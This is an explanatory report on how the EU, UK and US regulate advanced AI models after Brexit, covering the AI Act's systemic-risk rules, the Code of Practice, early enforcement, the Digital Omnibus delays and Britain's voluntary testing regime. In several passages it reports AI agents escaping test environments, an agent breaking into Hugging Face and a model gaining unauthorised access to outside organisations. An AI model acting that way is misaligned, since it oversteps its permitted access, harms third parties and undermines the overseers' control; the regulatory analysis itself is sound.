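# Brexit, EU AI regulation and the transatlantic divide over how to govern advanced AI

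## What is being compared, and what did Brexit change?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States govern the developers of the most capable AI systems in different ways. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for those developers. The UK left the EU before the European Commission proposed the Act, and it relies on a government testing institute and the developers' voluntary cooperation. The US federal government works mainly through voluntary arrangements, though it has occasionally used export controls, and some states have passed their own laws. Most of the developers are based in the United States or China, so European and British officials deal largely with foreign companies.

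### Rules on models and rules on uses

An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Its developer trains it on large amounts of data, and other companies can then build different products on it. An advanced model, or frontier model, is one of the most capable general models available at a given time, so the models that count as advanced change as the technology improves. The AI Act uses a wider term, "general-purpose AI model", for any model able to perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable of these have extra duties under the Act because their models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk".

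Most older law that touches AI regulates particular uses. An employment regulator can ask whether a hiring tool turns down qualified women more often than qualified men. A medical regulator can ask how often a diagnostic device misses a tumour. Both regulators know who could get hurt and roughly what good performance looks like. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) saw merit in this approach, since an AI system that helps decide on medical treatment deserves closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, and a single rule may suit neither. They pointed to the British police, whose professional college wrote guidance on live facial recognition under existing human rights and data protection law, with no new statute. But they also noted that such guidance protects people only as well as the statute underneath it.

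A general model fits badly into this scheme. The same model can summarise a patient's notes, screen job applications and search software for security holes, and no single regulator is responsible for all these uses. Roberts and colleagues thought the weaknesses of the British approach were most serious for such models. A model can also cause harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs from three parties noted that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. A rule on models would cover such a case, unlike rules about hiring or medicine, because it applies to the developer whatever the model is used for.

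To apply rules on models, a regulator has to judge what a model could do, often without knowing what people will do with it, and the line between an ordinary model and a dangerous one can go out of date quickly. The European Commission had designed its draft law mainly around uses, but by 2023, as Roberts and colleagues observed, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) were forcing legislators to revise it. The final Act contains rules for both uses and models, which causes a good deal of confusion. A "high-risk system" in the Act is an AI system in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, or a safety part of a regulated product. Because the term describes the use, a fairly simple program can be high-risk, while a far more powerful model may fall under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

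### Four questions on which governments differ

The plainest difference between governments is whether they place legal duties on developers or rely on voluntary promises. They can also step in before the public gets a model or wait until something has gone wrong. Waiting is riskier when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can keep and run a copy, so withdrawing the original achieves little. Governments also differ on who checks developers' safety claims and what happens to developers that break the rules.

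| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal or voluntary?** | Legal duties for developers of general-purpose models | Voluntary for model developers; existing laws cover many uses | Voluntary at federal level; legal duties in some states |
| **Before or after release?** | Both, but a developer needs no licence to release a model | Testing before release where the developer agrees; existing laws apply mainly once a product is in use | Federal testing before release by agreement; state duties vary |
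| **Who checks?** | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but is not a regulator; existing regulators check uses | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements; state authorities enforce state laws |
| **What happens on a breach?** | Fines, orders to correct the problem, limits on access to the market | No penalty for declining a test; ordinary penalties under existing laws | No penalty in the voluntary arrangements themselves; penalties under state laws; occasional federal export controls |

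The powers in the EU column are very new. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Since August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler). These requests don't show how the office will act when a large developer refuses to change something.

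The weak point in the British column is the word "agrees". The AI minister told Parliament in October that officials had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). They succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a body with a legal right of access would have had less need to negotiate for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded that cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model in time, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about a risk.

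The EU's AI Office has the right to demand access, while Britain's AISI has to ask for it, but on the eve of enforcement the EU had fewer people to use that access. Narayan put AISI's technical staff at more than 100. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the EU's model evaluation unit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the AI Office has other units and AISI does a lot of research.

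Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, described a US preference for voluntary frameworks and sector-by-sector oversight, and a bipartisan reluctance to over-regulate. They were writing about federal policy, and state laws make the US approach as a whole hard to sum up in one word.

### What Brexit changed

British voters chose to leave the EU in a referendum on 23 June 2016. The UK left on 31 January 2020, but EU law continued to apply there until a transition period ended on 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the AI Act less than four months later, on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024.

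Britain therefore had no part in making the Act. It had no minister in the Council, where the governments of the member states vote on EU laws, and no members in the European Parliament. As a member, Britain could have voted on the Act but not vetoed it, because the Council passes such laws by a qualified majority. If the Act had passed over British objections, it would have applied directly in Britain, as EU regulations do in every member state. Now that Britain is outside the EU, its Parliament can copy the Act, ignore it or write a different law.

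It is less clear whether Brexit also changed what British governments wanted. In 2018, while the UK was still an EU member, the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and left AI to existing regulators. A government white paper of March 2023 kept this approach. The preference for regulating uses of AI therefore predates the UK's departure but not the referendum. Roberts and colleagues still link it partly to Brexit, because ministers made growth through new technology a central priority after the referendum, and the white paper's light touch matched their wider post-Brexit policy on regulation. The evidence does not separate these causes, but leaving the EU clearly removed an outside law that would have overridden the British preference.

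The break was also less complete than the dates suggest. *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence* (Szczepański, 2024), written for members of the European Parliament, explains that the Act applies to British companies that operate in the EU or whose AI systems produce output that has an effect there. A House of Commons committee also warned in 2023 that parts of the Act might apply directly in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, which keeps some EU rules on goods in force there.

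Britain also kept much of the EU law that predates the AI Act. The most important for AI is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which took effect in 2018 and governs how organisations collect and use personal data. Britain carried it into domestic law when the transition ended. Parliament has since amended this "UK GDPR", but it still covers personal data in training sets and many automated decisions about individuals. A British company that uses AI to sort loan applications therefore follows rules that came from the EU, even though the AI Act does not apply to its business in Britain.

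Cybersecurity law has a similar history. Britain's 2018 rules on the security of essential services implemented an EU directive, which the EU replaced after Brexit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) judged that the changes in Britain's own replacement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, are largely in line with the new EU version. In October 2026 the government proposed an AI amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, Britain's first statutory power over foreign model developers will come from a bill that updates rules of EU origin.

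Leaving the EU also complicated lawmaking within Britain. EU law had given England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland common rules in many areas that are otherwise devolved, and the devolved governments now hold some of those powers. According to Roberts and colleagues, ministers who wanted a British equivalent of the AI Act could base it on powers reserved to Westminster, such as data protection, get the devolved administrations' consent, or legislate without that consent and break a constitutional convention.

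Whether Britain will pass a law on advanced models remains unsettled. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. His reason had little to do with Europe. He feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed such a law, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. They disagree about how much bargaining power a medium-sized market has over American companies. Brexit left Britain legally free to make this decision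 itself, but it also means that Britain bargains with those companies without the EU.

### The AI safety community and its neighbours

Much of the debate over these arrangements comes from the AI safety community, a loose name for the researchers, organisations and writers whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of them worry most about misuse, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Others worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. They have no common programme. Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in the AI developer Anthropic, said on the same television programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause, while many people with similar fears work at the laboratories that train AI. People outside the community now share these fears too. Constantin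 notes that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

Civil rights groups start from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of personal data. They take it seriously when a mediocre program wrongly refuses someone a job or a benefit, even though this hardly counts as a catastrophic risk. Companies look at costs, legal certainty and whether they can sell the same product everywhere. Economists concerned with growth ask how a rule affects investment and productivity, and the potential gains from AI are large. The business committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade. Many people hold more than one of these concerns, but how they rank them affects how they judge a law.

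Critics who disagree about whether the EU has weakened its AI law may be talking about different parts of it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's recent amendment of the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to 高. The rules on hiring software had been due in August 2026, so protection against biased hiring tools will arrive sixteen months late. The amendment did much less to set back people worried about loss of control, since the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 as planned.

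The growth argument often comes with the slogan that America innovates and Europe regulates, which describes a real gap but explains it poorly. Chhangani and Kumar put American output at about forty large foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) in 2025, against about fifteen from China and three from the EU. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, lists more immediate obstacles for Europe in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, its account of a visit by American state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. These are fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the loss of skilled people, and limited access to data and computing power. The account adds that the AI Act can hardly account for Europe's lag when many of its provisions had yet to take effect. That is a fair point, but investors can react to a law before it applies.

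The slogan's description of the United States also needs correcting. The visiting lawmakers came from states actively interested in regulating AI, and as they left for Europe the White House was about to issue an executive order aimed at overriding certain state AI laws. The federal government has also restricted trade in the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips to many European countries, a rule the Trump administration later repealed.

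## What does EU law require of the companies that build the most advanced models?

A company that offers one of the most capable AI models in the EU must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need permission to release the model. These duties are in a fairly short chapter of the AI Act. The chapter fits awkwardly with the rest of the law because legislators added it while negotiating a proposal about something else.

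### Rules for AI systems, and a chapter added later

Most of the Act concerns AI systems and sorts them by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, lists four levels. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or scores loan applicants. Companies may sell these systems only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. The third level requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic image. The fourth covers all remaining systems, including most AI in everyday use, which face no new rules.

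*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, traces this structure to EU product safety law and describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" around a soft body of technical standards. The EU already regulates toys and lifts this way. The law sets general requirements, private standards organisations write the technical details, and a manufacturer that has checked its product against those standards can sell it in every member state.

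General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, and the Commission's original proposal did not cover them. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay in a newsletter on European growth, the Council was one week from settling its own draft when ChatGPT appeared. Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting inside the Commission, has since blamed alarm and time pressure for the quality of the result.

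The new chapter regulates models by what they can do. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

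### Which models pose "systemic risk"?

The Act defines systemic risk as harm from a model's unusually strong capabilities that could spread widely through the products that use it and affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody can measure this risk directly, even in a finished model, so Article 51 uses the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

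Developers can estimate the total on the back of an envelope. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

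For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model reached 3.6 times the threshold, which it crossed after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts the cumulative total, in which a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The legal figure would therefore be somewhat higher.

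A company chooses the size of its model and the amount of data before training starts, so it usually knows months ahead that it will cross the threshold. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It can argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

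The threshold covers many models that are no longer advanced and misses some strong ones. Garicano, in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, an earlier essay in the same newsletter, pointed out that GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1 had already reached it by early 2025. Models of that generation are now far behind the best. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, for a model that competed with much more expensive ones. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model like V3 that falls below it, but it can only designate a model that officials have noticed.

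The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that only a limited number of frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. This seems a smaller problem than the other two, because the developers that can make the calculation are mostly the ones that need to, and a start-up is unlikely to use 10^25 operations without knowing it. The difficulty is greater for a company that heavily retrains somebody else's model and does not know how much computing went into the original.

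### The extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. First, the developer must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, for example by asking it in many different ways for help with a biological weapon.

It must also assess and mitigate risks that could arise at EU level. The article covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it, which matters for models that break out of test environments before release.

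Developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

The last duty is cybersecurity, both for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on, so that nobody can steal the weights.

Article 55 sets out these four duties but does not specify how many tests are enough, whether outsiders must run them, or how much risk may remain when the company releases the model. Legislators left most of these details to a separate document.

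### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process convened by the AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, approved it on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its much longer chapter on safety and security covers only those with systemic risk.

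A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework for judging whether a model is too dangerous. It must define levels of risk in advance and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. It then identifies the risks of each new model, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company tests the model for each, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.

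The company next compares the results with the levels in its framework, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards and testing again, restricting the release, or holding the model back. It sends the AI Office a "model report", normally before release, with its evidence and reasons for going ahead. Outside evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

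The Code turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for a first report. A company has two days to report after it learns that its model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to the outside), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

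Under the Code, the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can use the model report to question that decision, but the Code sets no common numerical limit, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe. Two companies could get similar test results from similar models, reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, and both be following the Code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, the Elon Musk company behind the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and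 went far beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. The Code is one way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and a company that rejects it must find another. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. This gives companies an incentive to sign, though perhaps a modest one for a company with Meta's legal department.

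Signatories also get less protection than the makers of ordinary regulated products. European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one of these "harmonised standards", the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Legislators confirmed in a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, that the Code gives no such presumption. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it cannot assume that the AI Office will agree.

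For now, no developer can get the stronger protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet asked the standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to the Code as a comparable tool, and in practice it may be. The legal difference would matter if a signatory and the AI Office went to court.

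### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use Article 91 to demand the technical documentation and model report from a developer it suspects of, for example, skipping tests for biological risks. If those documents don't settle the question, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access, including to the source code if necessary. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

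Before taking the later steps, the office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The developer can then offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without admitting they broke any rule.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover at more than €9 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies where it is the higher figure, as it is for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million in revenue could in theory lose 15% of it. (Christoph also mentions a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or deny access, but Article 101, which governs fines on model developers, puts these offences under the same 3%.)

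Other EU digital laws allow larger fines, up to 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. But national regulators enforce the GDPR, and some have been slow and short of staff. The Commission fines model developers directly, so a company cannot benefit from basing its European headquarters in a country with a lenient regulator.

The office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission describes as its first tool in an answer on its AI Act help page. It will use its formal powers where these conversations are not enough. This approach is understandable because the office is small and needs engineers at the laboratories to explain things to it. But much of the supervision will happen in private, and outsiders will have trouble judging whether the conversations are productive.

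### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the title suggests. In the new EU rules for AI systems, the same phrase means a request that a company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be truthful. Under the rules for models, a developer that does not comply with a request risks a fine.

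The AI Office had a serious case to look into almost at once. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for such companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, observed that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

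Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the details. The office wanted to know about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It was also interested in the Hugging Face attack and in an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the 24 August batch.

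Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One likely difficulty is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment. But Article 55 expressly requires developers to deal with risks that stem from development. A court may eventually have to reconcile the two articles. If it reads the exemption broadly, the EU's rules would not cover some of the most worrying accidents if they happened before the model went on the market.

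By late November, the Commission had publicly gone no further than questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. That was still the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), along with an update from the AI Office to its advisory forum, and the newsletter mentioned no fines or recalls. But four months is a short time. When the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks the early investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously.

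The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026, after Grok produced sexual images of real people. It did so under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Staffing may limit what the EU does next. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. American politics may also limit what the EU does. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

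### The Digital Omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to use its powers over models, the EU postponed a large part of its rules for AI systems. The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2023, the Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems, due by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the Commission's extension to August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. A company that wanted to comply by August 2026 would have had to interpret the law's general requirements itself.

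Standards were only part of the problem. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that they are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways, and that the Act could legally have applied without them. But the Act could not work without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states had been slow to set these up, a delay that Caroli thinks mattered more. The legislators gave both reasons in the recitals.

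The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, although sources disagree on the adoption date and Parliament's own research service gives 29 May. The vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release on the day of the vote, *AI Act* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

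| Rules | Old date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
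| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For many systems the practical delay is longer than the table shows. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

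The Omnibus changed little in the law on advanced models. It removed the Commission's option of giving a code of practice general validity by a formal act, and it requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It left unchanged the threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the AI Office's powers over models and the fines.

The amendment strengthened the AI Office in one respect, by giving it sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border control and AI in regulated products. For the systems it oversees, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can impose daily penalties on companies that resist, of up to 5% of their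 average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be nearly €14 million a day.

The Act gives the office no comparable right to enter premises to check a model. Officials could therefore search a company's Dublin office when investigating a chatbot, but they would have to rely on documents and technical access when investigating the model inside it. In practice the two inquiries would probably overlap, which could lead to arguments about which evidence the office may use in each.

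### Does the delay fix anything?

Raposo thinks the delay mostly does not fix the Act's problems, because they lie in its design. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as health care, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Too few organisations are qualified to certify products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the extra time runs out. Raposo puts the extra time at seventeen months, although the dates are sixteen months apart. She praises the new ban on sexual imagery because legislators found a specific gap and closed it.

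Legislators reply that the missing pieces are on their way and that it would have been unreasonable to make companies pay for compliance before they had them. The standard published in October, a month after Raposo wrote, gives this some support, but one standard in more than three years is slow. Besides changing dates, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient to use no longer counts as high-risk. It also moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into its own sectoral law, and it lets certification bodies apply once instead of separately under each law. Raposo acknowledges some of these changes but doubts that they will work without more certifiers. She is probably right, since simplifying the paperwork does not increase the number of people trained to assess products such as surgical robots.

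Other critics object to the delay because they support the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with other European organisations, argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance, resources, timely standards and strong enforcement instead of reopening a law whose main safeguards had not yet begun to apply. AlgorithmWatch and Raposo agree that the unfinished work was the problem, but they disagree on the remedy because Raposo thinks the requirements themselves are too demanding.

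Most of this argument does not affect developers of advanced models. Their only extra time comes from an older transition period, which gives them until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The growth economists' case against the Act

The economic case against the Act is that it will keep Europe from sharing in a technological change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Garicano wants the law repealed. His main example is a start-up with an AI tutor, which the Act classes as high-risk because it is used in education. Before it can sell the tutor, the company needs a risk management system, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It must keep the documentation for ten years. These costs are largely fixed, so they are harder for a start-up to bear than for Microsoft,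 which can spread them over hundreds of millions of customers. A law partly aimed at large companies may therefore protect them from competitors. Garicano also counts more than fifty authorities that will share enforcement.

The later Silicon Continent essay adds the example of an American entrepreneur who builds such a tutor and has decided not to enter the European market. It also offers an explanation for the EU's approach to lawmaking. The EU's budget is about 1% of its national income, so ambitious officials in Brussels build their careers by passing laws instead of spending money. The people who negotiated a law's exact wording are then reluctant to undo it.

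The argument about fixed costs is serious, and it applies with some force to the high-risk rules. But Garicano overstates the burden in his example. He writes that the tutor's maker would need a certificate from an outside authority, but the maker would assess its own product. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently need outside certification, as a recital to the European Union's amendment confirms. The entrepreneur's story is also a single, second-hand account, and it concerns rules that had not yet begun to apply.

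The argument is much weaker against the rules for advanced models. A company with the money to train a model using 10^25 operations can generally afford to document the training, and most start-ups will never come near that threshold. The complaint about fifty authorities does not apply either, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The essay also objects that the chapter on models has produced hundreds of pages of non-binding codes and guidelines. This description is fair, though the companies most affected were willing to sign the longest of these documents.

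Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness these critics often cite, called for a pause in the phase of the Act that covers high-risk systems. The EU has since agreed to something close to that. The Commission proposed the change fifteen months after the Act entered into force, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that Brussels has no mechanism for correcting itself. A defender of the essay could reply that the EU moved the dates but kept most of the substance, much as Raposo says.

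The Commission defends the Act as a way to build trust in AI. People often cannot find out why an AI system turned them down for a job or a benefit, and the Commission thinks existing law does not protect them well enough. If they trusted such systems more, they might also use them more, which would help growth. The economists would want to see evidence for that last step, but there is little so far because most of the relevant rules will not apply for another year. Garicano concedes that many of the complaints AI companies make about Europe stem from other laws. Meta cited data protection when it held back models, and Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

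## How does Britain oversee advanced AI without an AI law?

Britain has no law on advanced AI models and no regulator responsible for them. Existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, and AISI tests the most capable models if the developers let it. Ministers from both main parties have said binding rules would eventually follow. So far Parliament has granted only narrower powers, and the one measure that might apply to foreign developers was added late to a cybersecurity bill.

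### The white paper and the Bletchley summit

Conservative ministers set out the first half of this system in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. If a bank uses AI to decide loan applications, for instance, the financial regulator might ask whether the bank can explain a refusal, whether it treats similar applicants alike, which manager is responsible for the system, and how a customer can challenge the result.

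The principles had no legal force. Ministers said they might later require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but the Conservatives left office in July 2024 without legislating. A regulator could apply the principles only as far as its existing powers allowed, and no regulator had powers over general-purpose models themselves. OpenAI had released GPT-4, one such model, two weeks before the white paper. Ministers recognised that these models did not fit the scheme, but thought it too early for specific rules.

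More than three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, looked at how well existing laws protect people. The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and noted that no single body coordinates the regulators. It was especially critical of AI developers' freedom to pass liability on to their customers. A small employer that buys a staff-monitoring tool may be liable for the tool's mistakes, even though the employer didn't build it and probably can't inspect it.

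The second half of the system began in 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, became much more worried about advanced models. His government set up a £100 million taskforce to study them and, on 1 and 2 November, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with the leading developers that governments should help test models before and after release.

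The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation for advanced AI safety. Sunak argued that a government could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet understand, and should build up expertise first. The EU's experience partly supports him, since its computing threshold was out of date within a couple of years. But his argument explains why Britain delayed detailed safety standards better than it explains why Britain relied on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. Parliament could have given the institute a right to see models without deciding what counts as safe.

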